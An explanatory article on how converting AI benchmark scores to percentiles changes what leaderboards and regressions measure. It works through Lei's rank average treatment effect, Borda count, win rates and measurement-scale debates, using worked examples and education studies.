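# Percentile-normalised benchmark scores in AI evaluation: what a regression on ranks estimates and when it misleads

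## How benchmark scores become percentiles, and what changes when they do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to measure how well AI models solve mathematics problems, write software or refuse dangerous requests. The result is a raw score, such as the percentage of answers that were correct or the percentage of responses that were safe. A set of benchmarks run on the same models is called an evaluation suite, and the team running it usually wants to combine the scores into one number. But benchmarks rarely share a scale. A score of 70% on a hard mathematics test does not mean the same thing as 70% on an easy safety test, and some benchmarks are not scored as percentages.

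Percentile normalisation replaces a model's raw benchmark score with its standing among a set of models, called the reference pool. A model that scores at least as high as 80% of the pool gets a percentile-normalised score of 80, whatever the benchmark.

Converting benchmark scores to percentiles raises few new questions for a league table. It raises more when someone uses the percentiles to measure the effect of a change to a model. Economists also convert school test scores and incomes to ranks, and Lei (2024), in *Causal Interpretation of Regressions With Ranks*, worked out what their estimates mean. In a randomised comparison, they reflect a probability of coming out ahead rather than an average gain.

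### Interventions, outcomes and estimands

An intervention is a change that somebody makes to a model in order to alter its scores, such as extra safety training, a different mix of training data, or new software around the model. The model with the change is the treated version, and the model without it is the untreated version. Suppose a model gives safe responses to 70% of the prompts in a safety benchmark, and would give safe responses to 78% after extra safety training. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes and write them as Y(0) and Y(1). They are called "potential" because in most fields researchers can observe only one of the two. For example, a pupil spends the year in either a small class or a large one. AI researchers can often observe both outcomes, by keeping a copy of the model from before the training and testing both versions.

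The 8-point difference is the effect on this one model. The average of such differences over many models is the raw effect, or the average treatment effect in textbook terms.

An estimand is the quantity that a statistical procedure would return with unlimited data. The term is useful because an analyst can carry out a procedure correctly and still estimate something other than the quantity of interest. In a randomised comparison, the estimand of a regression of raw scores on a yes-or-no treatment variable is the raw effect. If percentiles replace the raw scores, the estimand becomes what Lei calls the rank average treatment effect, or rank-ATE.

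### Five models and two benchmarks

This example uses five invented models, a mathematics benchmark and a safety benchmark, with higher scores better on both. A model's percentile on a benchmark is the share of models, including itself, that score at or below its score. Model C scores 66 in mathematics, and only C, D and E score 66 or lower, so C's percentile is 3/5, or 60%. The last two columns show each model's average results across the two benchmarks.

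| Model | Maths, raw | Maths, percentile | Safety, raw | Safety, percentile | Mean raw score | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 100 | 88 | 20 | 91.5 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 92 | 100 | 81 | 90 |
| C | 66 | 60 | 91 | 80 | 78.5 | 70 |
| D | 64 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 77 | 50 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 89 | 40 | 64.5 | 30 |

Model A has the best mean raw score by more than ten points but comes third on mean percentile. In mathematics, its 25-point lead over B becomes a gap of 20 percentile points, the same as C's two-point lead over D. On the safety benchmark, all the models score within four raw points of each other, but A comes last and so falls 80 percentile points behind B. Neither ranking is wrong, and the table doesn't show which better reflects what matters. The percentiles do if those four points separate a model that is fit for release from one that is not, and the raw scores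 do if the four points are noise.

Percentiles also have a fixed total for a given number of models. With five models and no ties, they are always 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with an average of 60. Adding five points to every model's mathematics score therefore changes no percentile. An analyst who ranks the treated versions only among themselves can't detect an intervention that helps every model equally. The analyst can detect it by ranking treated and untreated versions together, or by ranking both against a separate reference pool.

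Two other common conversions, z-scores (the distance from the average, in standard deviations) and min-max scaling (lowest score 0, highest score 1), keep the gaps between models in proportion. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a methodology for scoring countries, points out that both are linear functions of the raw score, whereas percent ranks are not. Min-max scaling would put B, C and D at 0.55, 0.47 and 0.44 in mathematics, close together and far below A's 1. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the loss of these distances as a drawback of ranking but still treats rankings as an important way to compare models.

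### Three names for one order

Averaging percentiles is close to two older methods, Borda count and mean win rate. Borda count comes from voting theory and here treats each benchmark as a voter. On each benchmark, the last of *n* models gets no points, the next gets one, and so on up to *n* − 1 for the first. Each model's points are then added up across benchmarks. Mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over benchmarks.

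When there are no ties and every model has a score on every benchmark, the three methods rank the models in the same order. A model that beats *b* others on a benchmark gets *b* Borda points, a win rate of *b*/(*n* − 1) and a percentile of (*b* + 1)/*n*. Each rises linearly with *b*, so their averages over benchmarks rise linearly with the average of *b*. A model with mean win rate *W* therefore has a mean percentile of ((*n* − 1)*W* + 1)/*n*. In the table, the Borda totals for B, C, A, D and E are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the mean win rates are 87.5%, 62.5%, 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. By the formula, B's mean percentile is 90%.

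*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) states that Borda count and mean win rate agree under the same condition of no ties. Its win rate counts the model itself among the models it matches, which makes it identical to the percentile-normalised score.

Both conditions matter. If one benchmark covers five models and another a hundred, a model that beats three on the first and 60 on the second gets 3 and 60 Borda points, so the larger benchmark dominates the total. Its percentiles are 80 and 61, which an average can treat evenly. With ties, the result depends on a convention. *AI Cartography* (2026) counts only the models strictly below and divides by *n* − 1, while *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each side of a tie half a win. If all five models on a safety benchmark score 100%, counting "at or below" gives every model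 100, counting "strictly below" gives every model 0, and half-wins give every model 50. This does no harm within one leaderboard, because all the models move together, but percentiles from two sources with different conventions may not be comparable.

### Where leaderboards use ranks

The rank-clippies leaderboard uses percentiles openly. It gathers models' ranks from public leaderboards, such as software-engineering tests, terminal-agent tests and arenas where people vote for the better answer. *Robust LLM Benchmark Aggregation*, the project's description, defines the percentile as rank divided by the number of models evaluated, so that ranks from a small expert benchmark can be compared with ranks from a large public arena. Lower percentiles are better, the reverse of the convention in the table above. A model's final score is the median of its percentiles, which the project prefers to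 the mean because one odd benchmark affects it less.

According to *LLM Rankings*, the page with the live results, a model with only two benchmarks also gets a penalty of 0.10, and a model with only one gets a penalty of 0.25. Model A from the table, first of five in mathematics and last of five in safety, would have percentiles of 0.2 and 1.0, a median of 0.6 and, with the penalty, a final score of 0.70. Model B would score 0.40. The site then sorts models into tiers. A model joins a tier if the middle half of its percentiles overlaps with the tier leader's, so small differences in rank have little effect on a model's tier.

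Ranking models by their median percentile no longer corresponds to a Borda count. A model that comes first on two of three benchmarks and last on the third still has an excellent median. That may be reasonable for choosing a coding assistant, but it is harder to defend if the third benchmark is the only one that tests safety.

The leaderboard for MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification, ranks models by Borda count. Each task's ranking of the models counts as one vote, and the leaderboard also shows average scores. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expands the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

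Mean win rate is best known from HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues wrote that averaging the raw metrics would be easy to understand, but they thought it dubious to average different kinds of quantities. They chose the win rate because it keeps its meaning when units differ, though they added that nobody can interpret it without knowing the full set of models compared. HELM has since moved its capabilities leaderboard to mean scores, but a medical offshoot, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), kept the win rate. *MedHELM* compared nine models on 35 benchmarks and reported both summaries, which put different models first by small margins. DeepSeek R1 led on win rate, 66% to o3-mini's 64%, and o3-mini led on average score, 0.77 to 0.75.

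### Percentiles as a measure of interventions

Researchers who study interventions mostly use raw scores or simple rescalings of them. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer compared candidate models with a baseline during training. The team used native scores within each benchmark, and combined benchmarks by rescaling each result linearly between a lower and an upper reference score. *How to train your model organism* (2026), on models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, divides capability scores by the base model's score and caps the ratio at 1. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares rates of harmful responses before and after further training. After one Llama model was trained on mathematics word problems, its rate fell well below the starting rate on one safety benchmark and rose above it on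 another. Converting the scores to percentiles would not have resolved this disagreement, because the raw rates had already moved in opposite directions.

The clearest exceptions come from machine-learning engineering, where AI agents enter old competitions from the website Kaggle that already have human leaderboards. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) scores an agent by the share of human competitors it beats, because the competitions differ in their metrics and score ranges. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used this score to test reinforcement learning on small artificial tasks. The training raised the percentile score of their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 29.12 to 38.56 with one agent framework, and from 25.99 to 28.72 with another.

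The larger gain came with a rise in the share of valid submissions, from 71.0% to 83.9%. If an invalid submission counts as zero, a little over half of the gain comes from making valid submissions more often, and the rest from valid submissions placing higher. On the same assumption, valid submissions under the second framework placed lower after training, and the average rose only because there were more of them.

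Zhang and colleagues ran four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, with the same models on the same tasks. They compared the harnesses in pairs within each combination of model and benchmark. OpenCode won 39 of its 54 comparisons, or 72%. This win rate counts every win equally, whatever the margin. With the model Kimi K2.7 on the office-work benchmark ClawMark, Codex CLI beat Pi CLI by 0.03 points (11.96 to 11.93), and OpenCode beat Codex CLI by about 58 points (70.36 to 11.96).

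Such studies are few, and their reference pools consist of human competitors or rival harnesses rather than treated and untreated models ranked together. Leaderboards remain the main use of percentiles. Applying Lei's result to safety training or a new data mix extends it, and that extension needs to be justified.

Economists' experience with percentile scores suggests why the extension is worthwhile. Lei's leading example is Alan Krueger's 1999 study of a Tennessee experiment that assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Krueger converted test scores to percentiles and found that pupils in small classes scored about 5 points higher in kindergarten and 8.6 points higher in first grade. Lei remarks that the size of the gap is harder to interpret than its direction.

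The five invented models show the same problem. If D gained 1.5 raw points on the safety benchmark, it would overtake C, and D's mean percentile would rise from 50 to 60. E would need 25 more raw points in mathematics to overtake D, which would raise E's mean percentile from 30 to 40. A's mean percentile would not change even if it scored a perfect 100 in mathematics. So if an intervention raises the average percentile by 10 points, we can't tell from that figure alone how much the raw scores improved.

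## What a regression on ranks estimates

Krueger (1999), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, analysed data on 11,600 Tennessee pupils and their teachers, from kindergarten through third grade. The experiment randomly assigned pupils to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. Krueger regressed pupils' test percentiles on class type and some control variables. Pupils in small classes scored higher than those in regular classes by about 5 percentile points in kindergarten, 8.6 in first grade, and 5 to 6 in second and third grade.

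The kindergarten figure can't quite be the gain that any pupil could expect from a smaller class, because the average percentile is fixed. A school system could not raise every pupil by five percentile points, even if it gave them all five more marks.

Many other studies face the same difficulty. Lei cites a survey by Denis Chetverikov and Daniel Wilhelm that found 119 papers using rank regressions in the top economics journals since 2013. Lei answers that a figure like Krueger's describes a contest between two pupils drawn at random, one from each kind of class.

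### A contest between two random draws

Let F₁ be the distribution of scores with the treatment and F₀ the distribution without it. Draw one score, Z₁, from F₁ and another, Z₀, independently from F₀. The rank average treatment effect is then

rank-ATE = P(Z₁ ≥ Z₀) − 1/2

The rank-ATE runs from −1/2 to 1/2, or from −50 to +50 percentile points, and zero means that a random member of either group is equally likely to outscore a random member of the other. On this reading, Krueger's 5 points mean that a random pupil from a small class outscores a random pupil from a regular class about 55% of the time. In first grade the figure is 58.6%. These comparisons are between different pupils, so the rank-ATE doesn't give the share of pupils who would do better in a small class than in a regular one.

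An equivalent formula is E[F₀(Z₁)] − 1/2, where F₀(Z₁) is the percentile a treated unit would have among the untreated. In kindergarten, small-class pupils would on average rank at the 55th percentile of the regular classes, whose own pupils average the 50th.

In an invented example, a researcher picks four of eight base models at random, gives them extra safety training and runs a safety benchmark on all eight. The treated models score 90, 84, 79 and 71, and the untreated ones score 82, 76, 73 and 65. Pairing each treated model with each untreated one gives 16 pairs. The models that scored 90 and 84 each beat all four untreated models, the one that scored 79 beats three, and the one that scored 71 beats one. The treated models therefore win 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%. The regression's estimate of the rank-ATE is 25 percentile points, which equals this win rate minus 50%.

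If we rank all eight models together from lowest to highest, the treated models come 2nd, 5th, 7th and 8th, an average of 5.5, and the untreated ones come 1st, 3rd, 4th and 6th, an average of 3.5. The gap of two places, divided by eight models, is again 25 percentile points. When no two scores tie, the difference in average percentile always equals the share of pairs in which the treated model scores higher, minus one half.

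Chen and Li (2026), in *Design-based theory for covariate adjustment in generalized pairwise comparisons*, treat the raw effect as the same kind of calculation. Both calculations assign a number to each treated-untreated pair and average those numbers. If the number is the difference between the two scores, the average is the raw effect, which is 7 points in the example. If it is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the average is the probability of coming out ahead. The pair 90 and 65 adds far more to the raw effect than the pair 79 and 76, but each counts as one win in the rank-ATE.

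### Why the regression converges to the rank-ATE

With a yes-or-no treatment and no other variables, the regression coefficient in a very large experiment is the difference between the two groups' average percentiles. Let π be the share of units that receive the treatment, and let p be P(Z₁ ≥ Z₀). The pooled distribution is F = πF₁ + (1 − π)F₀, so a unit's percentile in the pool is π times its percentile among the treated plus (1 − π) times its percentile among the untreated.

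A treated unit's percentile among the treated averages 1/2, because percentiles within a group spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its percentile among the untreated averages p. For an untreated unit, the corresponding averages are 1 − p among the treated and 1/2 among the untreated. Hence:

Mean percentile of the treated = π/2 + (1 − π)p

Mean percentile of the untreated = π(1 − p) + (1 − π)/2

Difference = p − 1/2

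A real experiment has a finite number of units, *n*, and takes its percentiles from the observed scores. Lei accounts for the resulting error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which implies that the largest error in these percentiles shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The difference between the two groups' average percentiles doesn't depend on the treated share π, but the averages themselves do. Suppose p is 75%. If a tenth of the models receive the training, the treated models average the 72.5th percentile and the untreated models the 47.5th. If nine tenths receive it, the averages are 52.5 and 27.5. Both are 20 points lower although the training works equally well, so neither average means much without the other.

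### What the theorem assumes

Lei's theorem requires each unit's raw score to depend only on that unit's own treatment. The requirement applies to raw scores because percentiles can't meet it. When a researcher trains one model and it overtakes another, the other model's percentile falls even though that model hasn't changed. The textbook result for average effects therefore doesn't carry over to percentiles automatically, and the proof has to use the mixture.

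Treatment must also be assigned at random, with the same probability for every unit. If developers choose which models to treat, the coefficient is still a difference between two groups, but it combines the effect of the treatment with differences that existed beforehand.

The theorem also assumes continuous scores, which rules out ties. Taken literally, the definition counts a tie as a win for the treated side. If every model scored 100% with or without the intervention, the formula would give +50 percentile points even though the intervention did nothing. Lei suggests adding a tiny random number to each score, which breaks ties at random. Counting a tie as half a win, as Chen and Li do, gives zero in this case without random numbers.

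Finally, Lei assumes that the units are independent draws from a population. This assumption is awkward for a few dozen AI models, and Chen and Li show how to do without it. They hold the units and their potential outcomes fixed, so only the assignment is random. The share of pairs that the treated side wins is then an unbiased estimate of the share it would win over all pairs of different units in the study.

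An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the example, there are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight. If the training had no effect on any score, 12 of those 70 choices would give the treated side at least 12 wins, so an apparent effect of 25 points or more would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

Software that treats each percentile as an independent measurement may also report the wrong margin of error, because every percentile depends on all the other scores. Lei defers to Chetverikov and Wilhelm on this problem. Their *Inference for rank-rank regressions* (2024) shows that the usual standard errors are invalid when both the outcome and the explanatory variable are ranks.

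Control variables, such as a model's size or release date, don't change what the regression estimates in a randomised experiment. Lei proves this for ordinary controls and for controls that interact with the treatment. Random assignment makes the treatment unrelated to the controls, so adding them leaves the treatment's coefficient the same in the limit of a large sample. Researchers add controls to make estimates more precise, but Chen and Li find that some natural-looking adjustments for pairwise comparisons give less precise estimates than no adjustment, particularly when the two groups differ in size.

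### Ranking among everyone, the treated or the untreated

The researcher with eight models could have ranked them against only the treated four, or only the untreated four. The mean percentiles would then look quite different:

| Models ranked against | Mean percentile, treated | Mean percentile, untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 68.75 | 43.75 | 25 |
| The four treated | 62.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
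| The four untreated | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

Lei gives an exact rule for these differences when there are no ties. Ranking against the *n*₁ treated units adds 1/(2*n*₁) to the coefficient, and ranking against the *n*₀ untreated units subtracts 1/(2*n*₀). Both corrections approach zero as the groups grow. Each is 12.5 percentile points with four models in each group and half a point with 100.

The corrections come from the convention of counting a model as scoring at or below itself, which gives models in the reference pool a small bonus that models outside it don't get. If each model's comparison with itself counts as half, all three rows of the table give exactly 25.

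Lei calls this agreement in large samples reference robustness. It holds for pools of treated units, untreated units or any mixture of the two, but not in general for pools that include other units.

Krueger's data contain such outsiders in a third group, the regular classes with an aide. If an analyst ranks all three groups together, the gap between small and regular classes depends partly on how each compares with the classes that had an aide. Krueger found that aides made little difference, so those classes resembled the regular ones and the reading of 55% is still a fair approximation.

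Ranking all the models together may distort results more in an AI experiment with several arms. Suppose a third of the models receive a rival method that puts them above all the others. If the rank-ATE between the other two groups is 24 points when they are ranked alone, it falls to 16 when all three groups are ranked together, because the top third adds nothing to the difference in rank between the other two. Ranking only the two groups under comparison avoids the problem.

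### Properties of the rank-ATE

The rank-ATE stays the same when an analyst applies any strictly increasing function to all the scores. Percent correct, its logarithm and its square put models in the same order, so they give the same rank-ATE. The raw effect lacks this invariance, though Lei points out that the raw effect has the other properties below. Invariance is an advantage for a benchmark whose scale is largely a matter of convention, but it also means that the rank-ATE can't reflect anything that depends on the size of a gap between scores.

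With continuous scores, the rank-ATE is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the treated and untreated labels changes its sign but not its size. It is therefore zero when the two groups have the same score distribution.

Another property, partial additivity, underlies reference robustness. For any pool that mixes only F₁ and F₀, the rank-ATE of the treated against the pool, minus that of the untreated against the pool, equals the rank-ATE of the treated against the untreated.

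The rank-ATE is also linear in each distribution separately. If half the treated models come from one family and half from another, their rank-ATE against a given set of untreated models is the average of the two families' figures. When the treated and untreated groups both mix the same two families, the pooled rank-ATE can be smaller than the rank-ATE within each family. Suppose each group is split equally between the families, training produces a rank-ATE of 40 points within each family, and every model in the second family outscores every model in the first, trained or not. Half of all treated-untreated pairs then contain models from different families. The treated model scores higher in half of those pairs and lower in the other half, whatever the training does, so they contribute zero on average and the pooled rank-ATE is 20 points.

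The raw effect, by contrast, is still 5 points when two families that each gain 5 points are combined. Adding a control variable for family to the rank regression doesn't recover the 40 points, because controls don't change the estimand. The analyst would have to rank models within their own families. *Conditional Rank-Rank Regression* (2024) does this for studies that compare ranks with ranks, after showing that slopes on pooled ranks no longer measure a rank correlation once the regression includes covariates.

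Because regression is linear, if an analyst averages each model's percentiles across several benchmarks and regresses the result on the treatment, the coefficient is the average of the separate rank-ATEs. An intervention with rank-ATEs of +25 percentile points in mathematics and −10 in safety gets +7.5. This average doesn't measure how often a treated model has a higher total score than an untreated one, which the analyst could find by ranking the totals. Chen and Li also allow other ranking rules, such as comparing two units on the most important outcome and using the next only if they tie.

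### Mann–Whitney and the ROC curve

Statisticians knew this probability long before economists began ranking test scores. The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, counts the pairs in which the score from one group is higher than the score from the other. In the example this statistic is 12, and dividing it by the 16 pairs gives the probability, 75%.

The same number, p (the rank-ATE plus one half), is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. The curve plots the share of treated models above a pass mark against the share of untreated models above it, as the mark moves from the highest score to the lowest. An area of 0.5 means that, on average, a model's score does not help predict whether the model was in the treated group.

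The whole ROC curve contains more information than its area. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, show that researchers can estimate the curve in a randomised experiment from pooled ranks alone. They give an example in which untreated scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treated scores follow one with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The area is 0.624, so the rank-ATE is 12.4 percentile points. In this example, 46.3% of treated scores exceed a level that only 10% of untreated scores reach, but the 10th percentile of treated scores is 1.56 lower than that of untreated scores.

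If these were safety scores, the intervention would look like a success on both the raw effect and the rank-ATE, even though it made the weakest tenth of results considerably worse. Anyone worried mainly about the least safe models should look at the curve or the raw scores in that range.

### The same gain among similar and dissimilar models

The normal distribution gives a simple formula for the relation between the raw effect and the rank-ATE. Suppose scores have standard deviation σ in both groups and the intervention raises the average by δ. The difference between a random treated score and a random untreated one then has mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, so

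rank-ATE = Φ(δ/(σ√2)) − 1/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the two groups differ in spread, √(σ₁² + σ₀²) replaces σ√2, which reproduces Li and Yu's 0.624.

| Standard deviation of scores | Raw effect of 2 | Raw effect of 5 | Raw effect of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.0 | 46.1 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 26.0 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 13.8 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 13.8 |

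The entries are rank-ATEs in percentile points. A raw gain of 2 points corresponds to 26 percentile points when the models' scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 5.6 when it is 10. The same improvement looks almost five times as large among models of similar ability. Readers therefore can't compare a percentile effect from a study of near-identical frontier models with one from a study of models of all sizes unless they also know the standard deviation of scores in each study.

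For small effects, the rank-ATE is about 28 percentile points for each standard deviation of improvement. It cannot exceed 50, so it levels off for large effects. In the top row, raising the raw effect from 5 to 10 adds only about 4 percentile points, because the treated models already score higher in nearly every pair.

The formula can also convert percentile points to standard deviations. If test scores were normal with equal spread, Krueger's 5 points would correspond to about 0.18 standard deviations and his 8.6 points to about 0.31. Education researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which are easier to compare across studies than percentile points. But the converted figures depend as much on the assumption of normality as on the data.

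Random error with an average of zero leaves the expected raw effect unchanged, but it can reduce the rank-ATE because it widens the spread of observed scores. In the case with a raw effect of 2 and a true standard deviation of 2, the rank-ATE is 26 points. If the benchmark has few questions and adds independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2, the rank-ATE falls to about 19, so the same intervention would look weaker on a shorter test.

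### Treatments that come in degrees

Many interventions vary in dose, such as adding more or fewer safety examples to a training set. Lei extends the theorem to regressions of pooled ranks on a randomly assigned dose. The coefficient converges to a weighted sum of rank-ATEs, one for each pair of doses, each comparing the higher dose with the lower. A pair's weight depends on how often the two doses occur and is proportional to the gap between them.

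With three equally common doses, 0, 1 and 2, the coefficient is

(τ₁₀ + τ₂₁ + 2τ₂₀)/6

where τ₂₀ is the rank-ATE of dose 2 against dose 0, and so on. Suppose τ₁₀ is 10 percentile points, τ₂₁ is also 10 and τ₂₀ is 19. The coefficient is then about 9.7 points per unit of dose. If the analyst recorded the doses as 0, 100 and 200 examples, it would be a hundredth of that.

To make results comparable across treatments, Lei rescales the dose so that the weights add up to one. The coefficient is then a weighted average of pairwise effects, so it must lie between −50 and +50. In this example it is (10 + 10 + 38)/4, or 14.5 points, whatever units the analyst used to record the dose.

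None of the weights is negative, so if every increase in dose helps, the coefficient will be positive. But it can also be positive when some increases hurt. Suppose dose 1 beats dose 0 by 30 points and beats dose 2 by 20, and dose 2 beats dose 0 by 10. The coefficient is +5 per unit, so a developer relying on it would favour the highest dose, even though the middle one is best. Comparing the doses in pairs would show that the middle one is best.

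When the dose is itself a percentile, the rescaling halves the coefficient. Lei cites an estimate by Raj Chetty and colleagues that children's income rank rises by 0.35 percentiles for each percentile increase in their parents' income rank. Half of 0.35 is 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points above an even chance. The child of the richer parents therefore has the higher income in 67.5% of pairs, when each pair is weighted by the gap between the parents' ranks. Parents' incomes were not randomly assigned, so this figure describes how the two generations' incomes are associated, not the effect of a richer upbringing.

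### Where the result stops

Ranks cause problems in the other methods economists use when they can't randomise the treatment itself. Suppose a laboratory offers safety training to a random half of outside developers. Some refuse it, and others would have done the training anyway. An instrumental-variable estimate divides the offer's effect on average scores by its effect on take-up. With raw scores and the standard assumptions, the result is the training's average effect among compliers, the developers who do the training only if they are offered it.

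With percentiles, the same calculation gives the change in the compliers' average standing among all the models in the study. That pool includes models from developers unaffected by the offer, so partial additivity no longer applies. These models may be common in some parts of the score range and rare in others, which changes how much each gain or loss counts. Lei shows that the estimate can have the opposite sign to the compliers' own rank-ATE. The remedy is to estimate the compliers' score distributions with and without the treatment, and to rank against those. Mao (2024), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistics in randomized trials with non-compliance*, develops a separate instrumental-variable estimator for this kind of effect and applies it to a large American study of job training.

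Regression discontinuity fails for a similar reason. In this design, a rule imposes the treatment above some cutoff, such as an amount of training compute, and the analyst compares models just above the cutoff with models just below it. If the percentiles come from the full sample, models far from the cutoff affect the estimate. Lei proposes ranking only the models near the cutoff against each other, which recovers the rank-ATE at the cutoff.

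## The case for percentiles: raw benchmark scores share no unit

An average of raw scores treats a point as worth the same on every benchmark and at every level, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. People who prefer percentiles think nobody has justified either assumption. Lei gives two reasons why economists turn outcomes into ranks: test scores have no natural unit, and a few extreme incomes can dominate an average. The first reason matters more for benchmarks. Percent correct depends on which questions the designers chose, and harder questions would have produced different gaps between the same models.

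### What a point is worth

Search engine research provides an example of scores that can't be meaningfully added together. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) discusses two standard measures: precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If every system returns the same number of documents for a query, each measure equals the number of relevant documents found divided by a constant. The two measures therefore rank the systems identically, and in one large evaluation they did so on every query.

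But when the researchers averaged each measure over all the queries and then ranked the systems, the two rankings differed, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order). Recall divides by the number of relevant documents that exist, which varies between queries, so finding one more relevant document raises the average more on queries that have few of them. Averaging percentiles would have removed the disagreement, because the two measures put the systems in the same order on each query. The problem is worse in an evaluation suite, because its benchmarks don't count the same thing.

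Going from 50% to 60% on a benchmark adds as many correct answers as going from 80% to 90%, but the first gain removes a fifth of the errors and the second removes half. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the gains are 0.41 and 0.81. Which measure is best depends on how the answers will be used, so it can't be determined from the score alone.

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales, where only the order of the numbers carries information, from interval scales, where the differences carry information too. Any strictly increasing function of ordinal scores is an equally good version of them. Stevens allowed averages only for interval scales and stronger ones. Ferrante and colleagues apply a related criterion, under which a statement is meaningful only if no permitted rescaling can change whether it is true. By that criterion, "A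 has the higher average" is not meaningful if benchmark scores are ordinal.

Suppose a researcher randomly gives intervention A to four models and intervention B to four others, then runs one benchmark on all eight:

| | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 62, 70, 78, 86 | 40, 72, 80, 98 |
| Mean raw score | 74 | 72.5 |
| Mean log-odds | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| Mean rank among the eight (8 is best) | 4.25 | 4.75 |

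A has the higher raw average, but B has the higher average log-odds. B also does better in the rank comparison, where its models win 9 of the 16 pairs. That result is the same on both scales because taking log-odds doesn't change the order of the models. Rescaling doesn't change which median is higher either. None of this proves that B is the better intervention, and someone worried about the model that scored 40 might reasonably choose A.

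This reversal is possible because, when each intervention's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, B's first score is below A's and its other three are above. If B had led in all four positions, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance, it would have had the higher average under every increasing rescaling. When one intervention dominates in this way, the choice of scale changes how large the difference looks but not which intervention leads, so a researcher should check for dominance before giving up on raw scores.

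Reversals happen in practice. Ferrante and colleagues recount Stephen Robertson's discussion of blind feedback, in which a search engine expands a query using its own top results. Blind feedback raised the arithmetic mean of one common measure but lowered its geometric mean, which amounts to averaging logarithms. Robertson thought that without a reason to prefer one scale, both results were equally valid and measured different things. He also suggested trying several transformations to see whether the conclusion holds, which is less drastic than converting everything to ranks.

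### Test scores in education

Economists have met the same difficulty in studying when the test-score gap between black and white American children opens up. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled reading scores from two national surveys while keeping the children in the same order. Plausible rescalings reversed the gap's growth between kindergarten and third grade in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other.

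In a follow-up, Bond and Lang pointed out that the order of the scores alone establishes little, since the same data fit both a small gap that shrinks after kindergarten and a gap that is absent at first and then grows. They tied the test scale to the education that pupils later attained, rather than using percentiles, so that differences in score have a meaning outside the test.

Such a link takes years to establish. Barlevy and Neal (2011) point out in *Pay for Percentile* that a new test can't be tied to adult outcomes until the children who took it have grown up. New AI benchmarks have a similar problem, since evaluators want to use them long before anyone knows what the scores predict.

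Barlevy and Neal designed a scheme to reward teachers for their pupils' progress without relying on the test's scale. It compares each pupil with others who began the year at the same level in similar classrooms, and gives the pupil a percentile within that group at the end of the year. The school authority adds up the percentiles of a teacher's pupils and pays a bonus in proportion to the total. Each pupil's percentile is the share of head-to-head contests that the teacher wins against teachers of similar pupils, which is much like Lei's reading of the rank-ATE.

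Barlevy and Neal favour ranks mainly because of their effect on teachers' incentives. To keep scores comparable from year to year, test designers have to repeat some questions or formats, and teachers then coach pupils for them. Barlevy and Neal cite a report that teachers in two districts dropped writing assignments and had pupils look for mistakes in prepared passages instead. A scheme based on ranks needs no common scale, so the authority can set an entirely new test each year. The argument applies quite well to AI, where evaluators who used percentiles could retire a benchmark once developers had trained on it, and compare treated and untreated models on a new one without first working out how the two scales correspond.

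But Barlevy and Neal claim less for percentiles than many leaderboard designers do. They deny that percentile units are a natural scale for skill. They also say that an authority can't use pupils' ranks to rank teachers by total classroom performance, because pupils' ranks omit the distances between them. Their scheme doesn't need such a ranking, but a leaderboard that averages percentiles is meant to provide one. Ranks also can't show whether pupils as a whole are improving, so Barlevy and Neal recommend a separate low-stakes test for that.

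*Pay for Percentile* rests on a theoretical model, but *Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China. Teachers who were offered pay for percentile outperformed teachers rewarded for their class's average score or average gain, and pupils throughout the class benefited. The trial supports using percentiles to set rewards, which is different from using them to measure the size of an effect.

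### The dispute over equal steps

Ferrante and colleagues proposed a different kind of ranking for search engines. One measure they criticised was reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first relevant result. In their example, system A puts the first relevant result in first place for one query and fourth place for another, while system B puts it in second place both times. A has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.625 versus 0.5), but B has the better mean position (2 versus 2.5).

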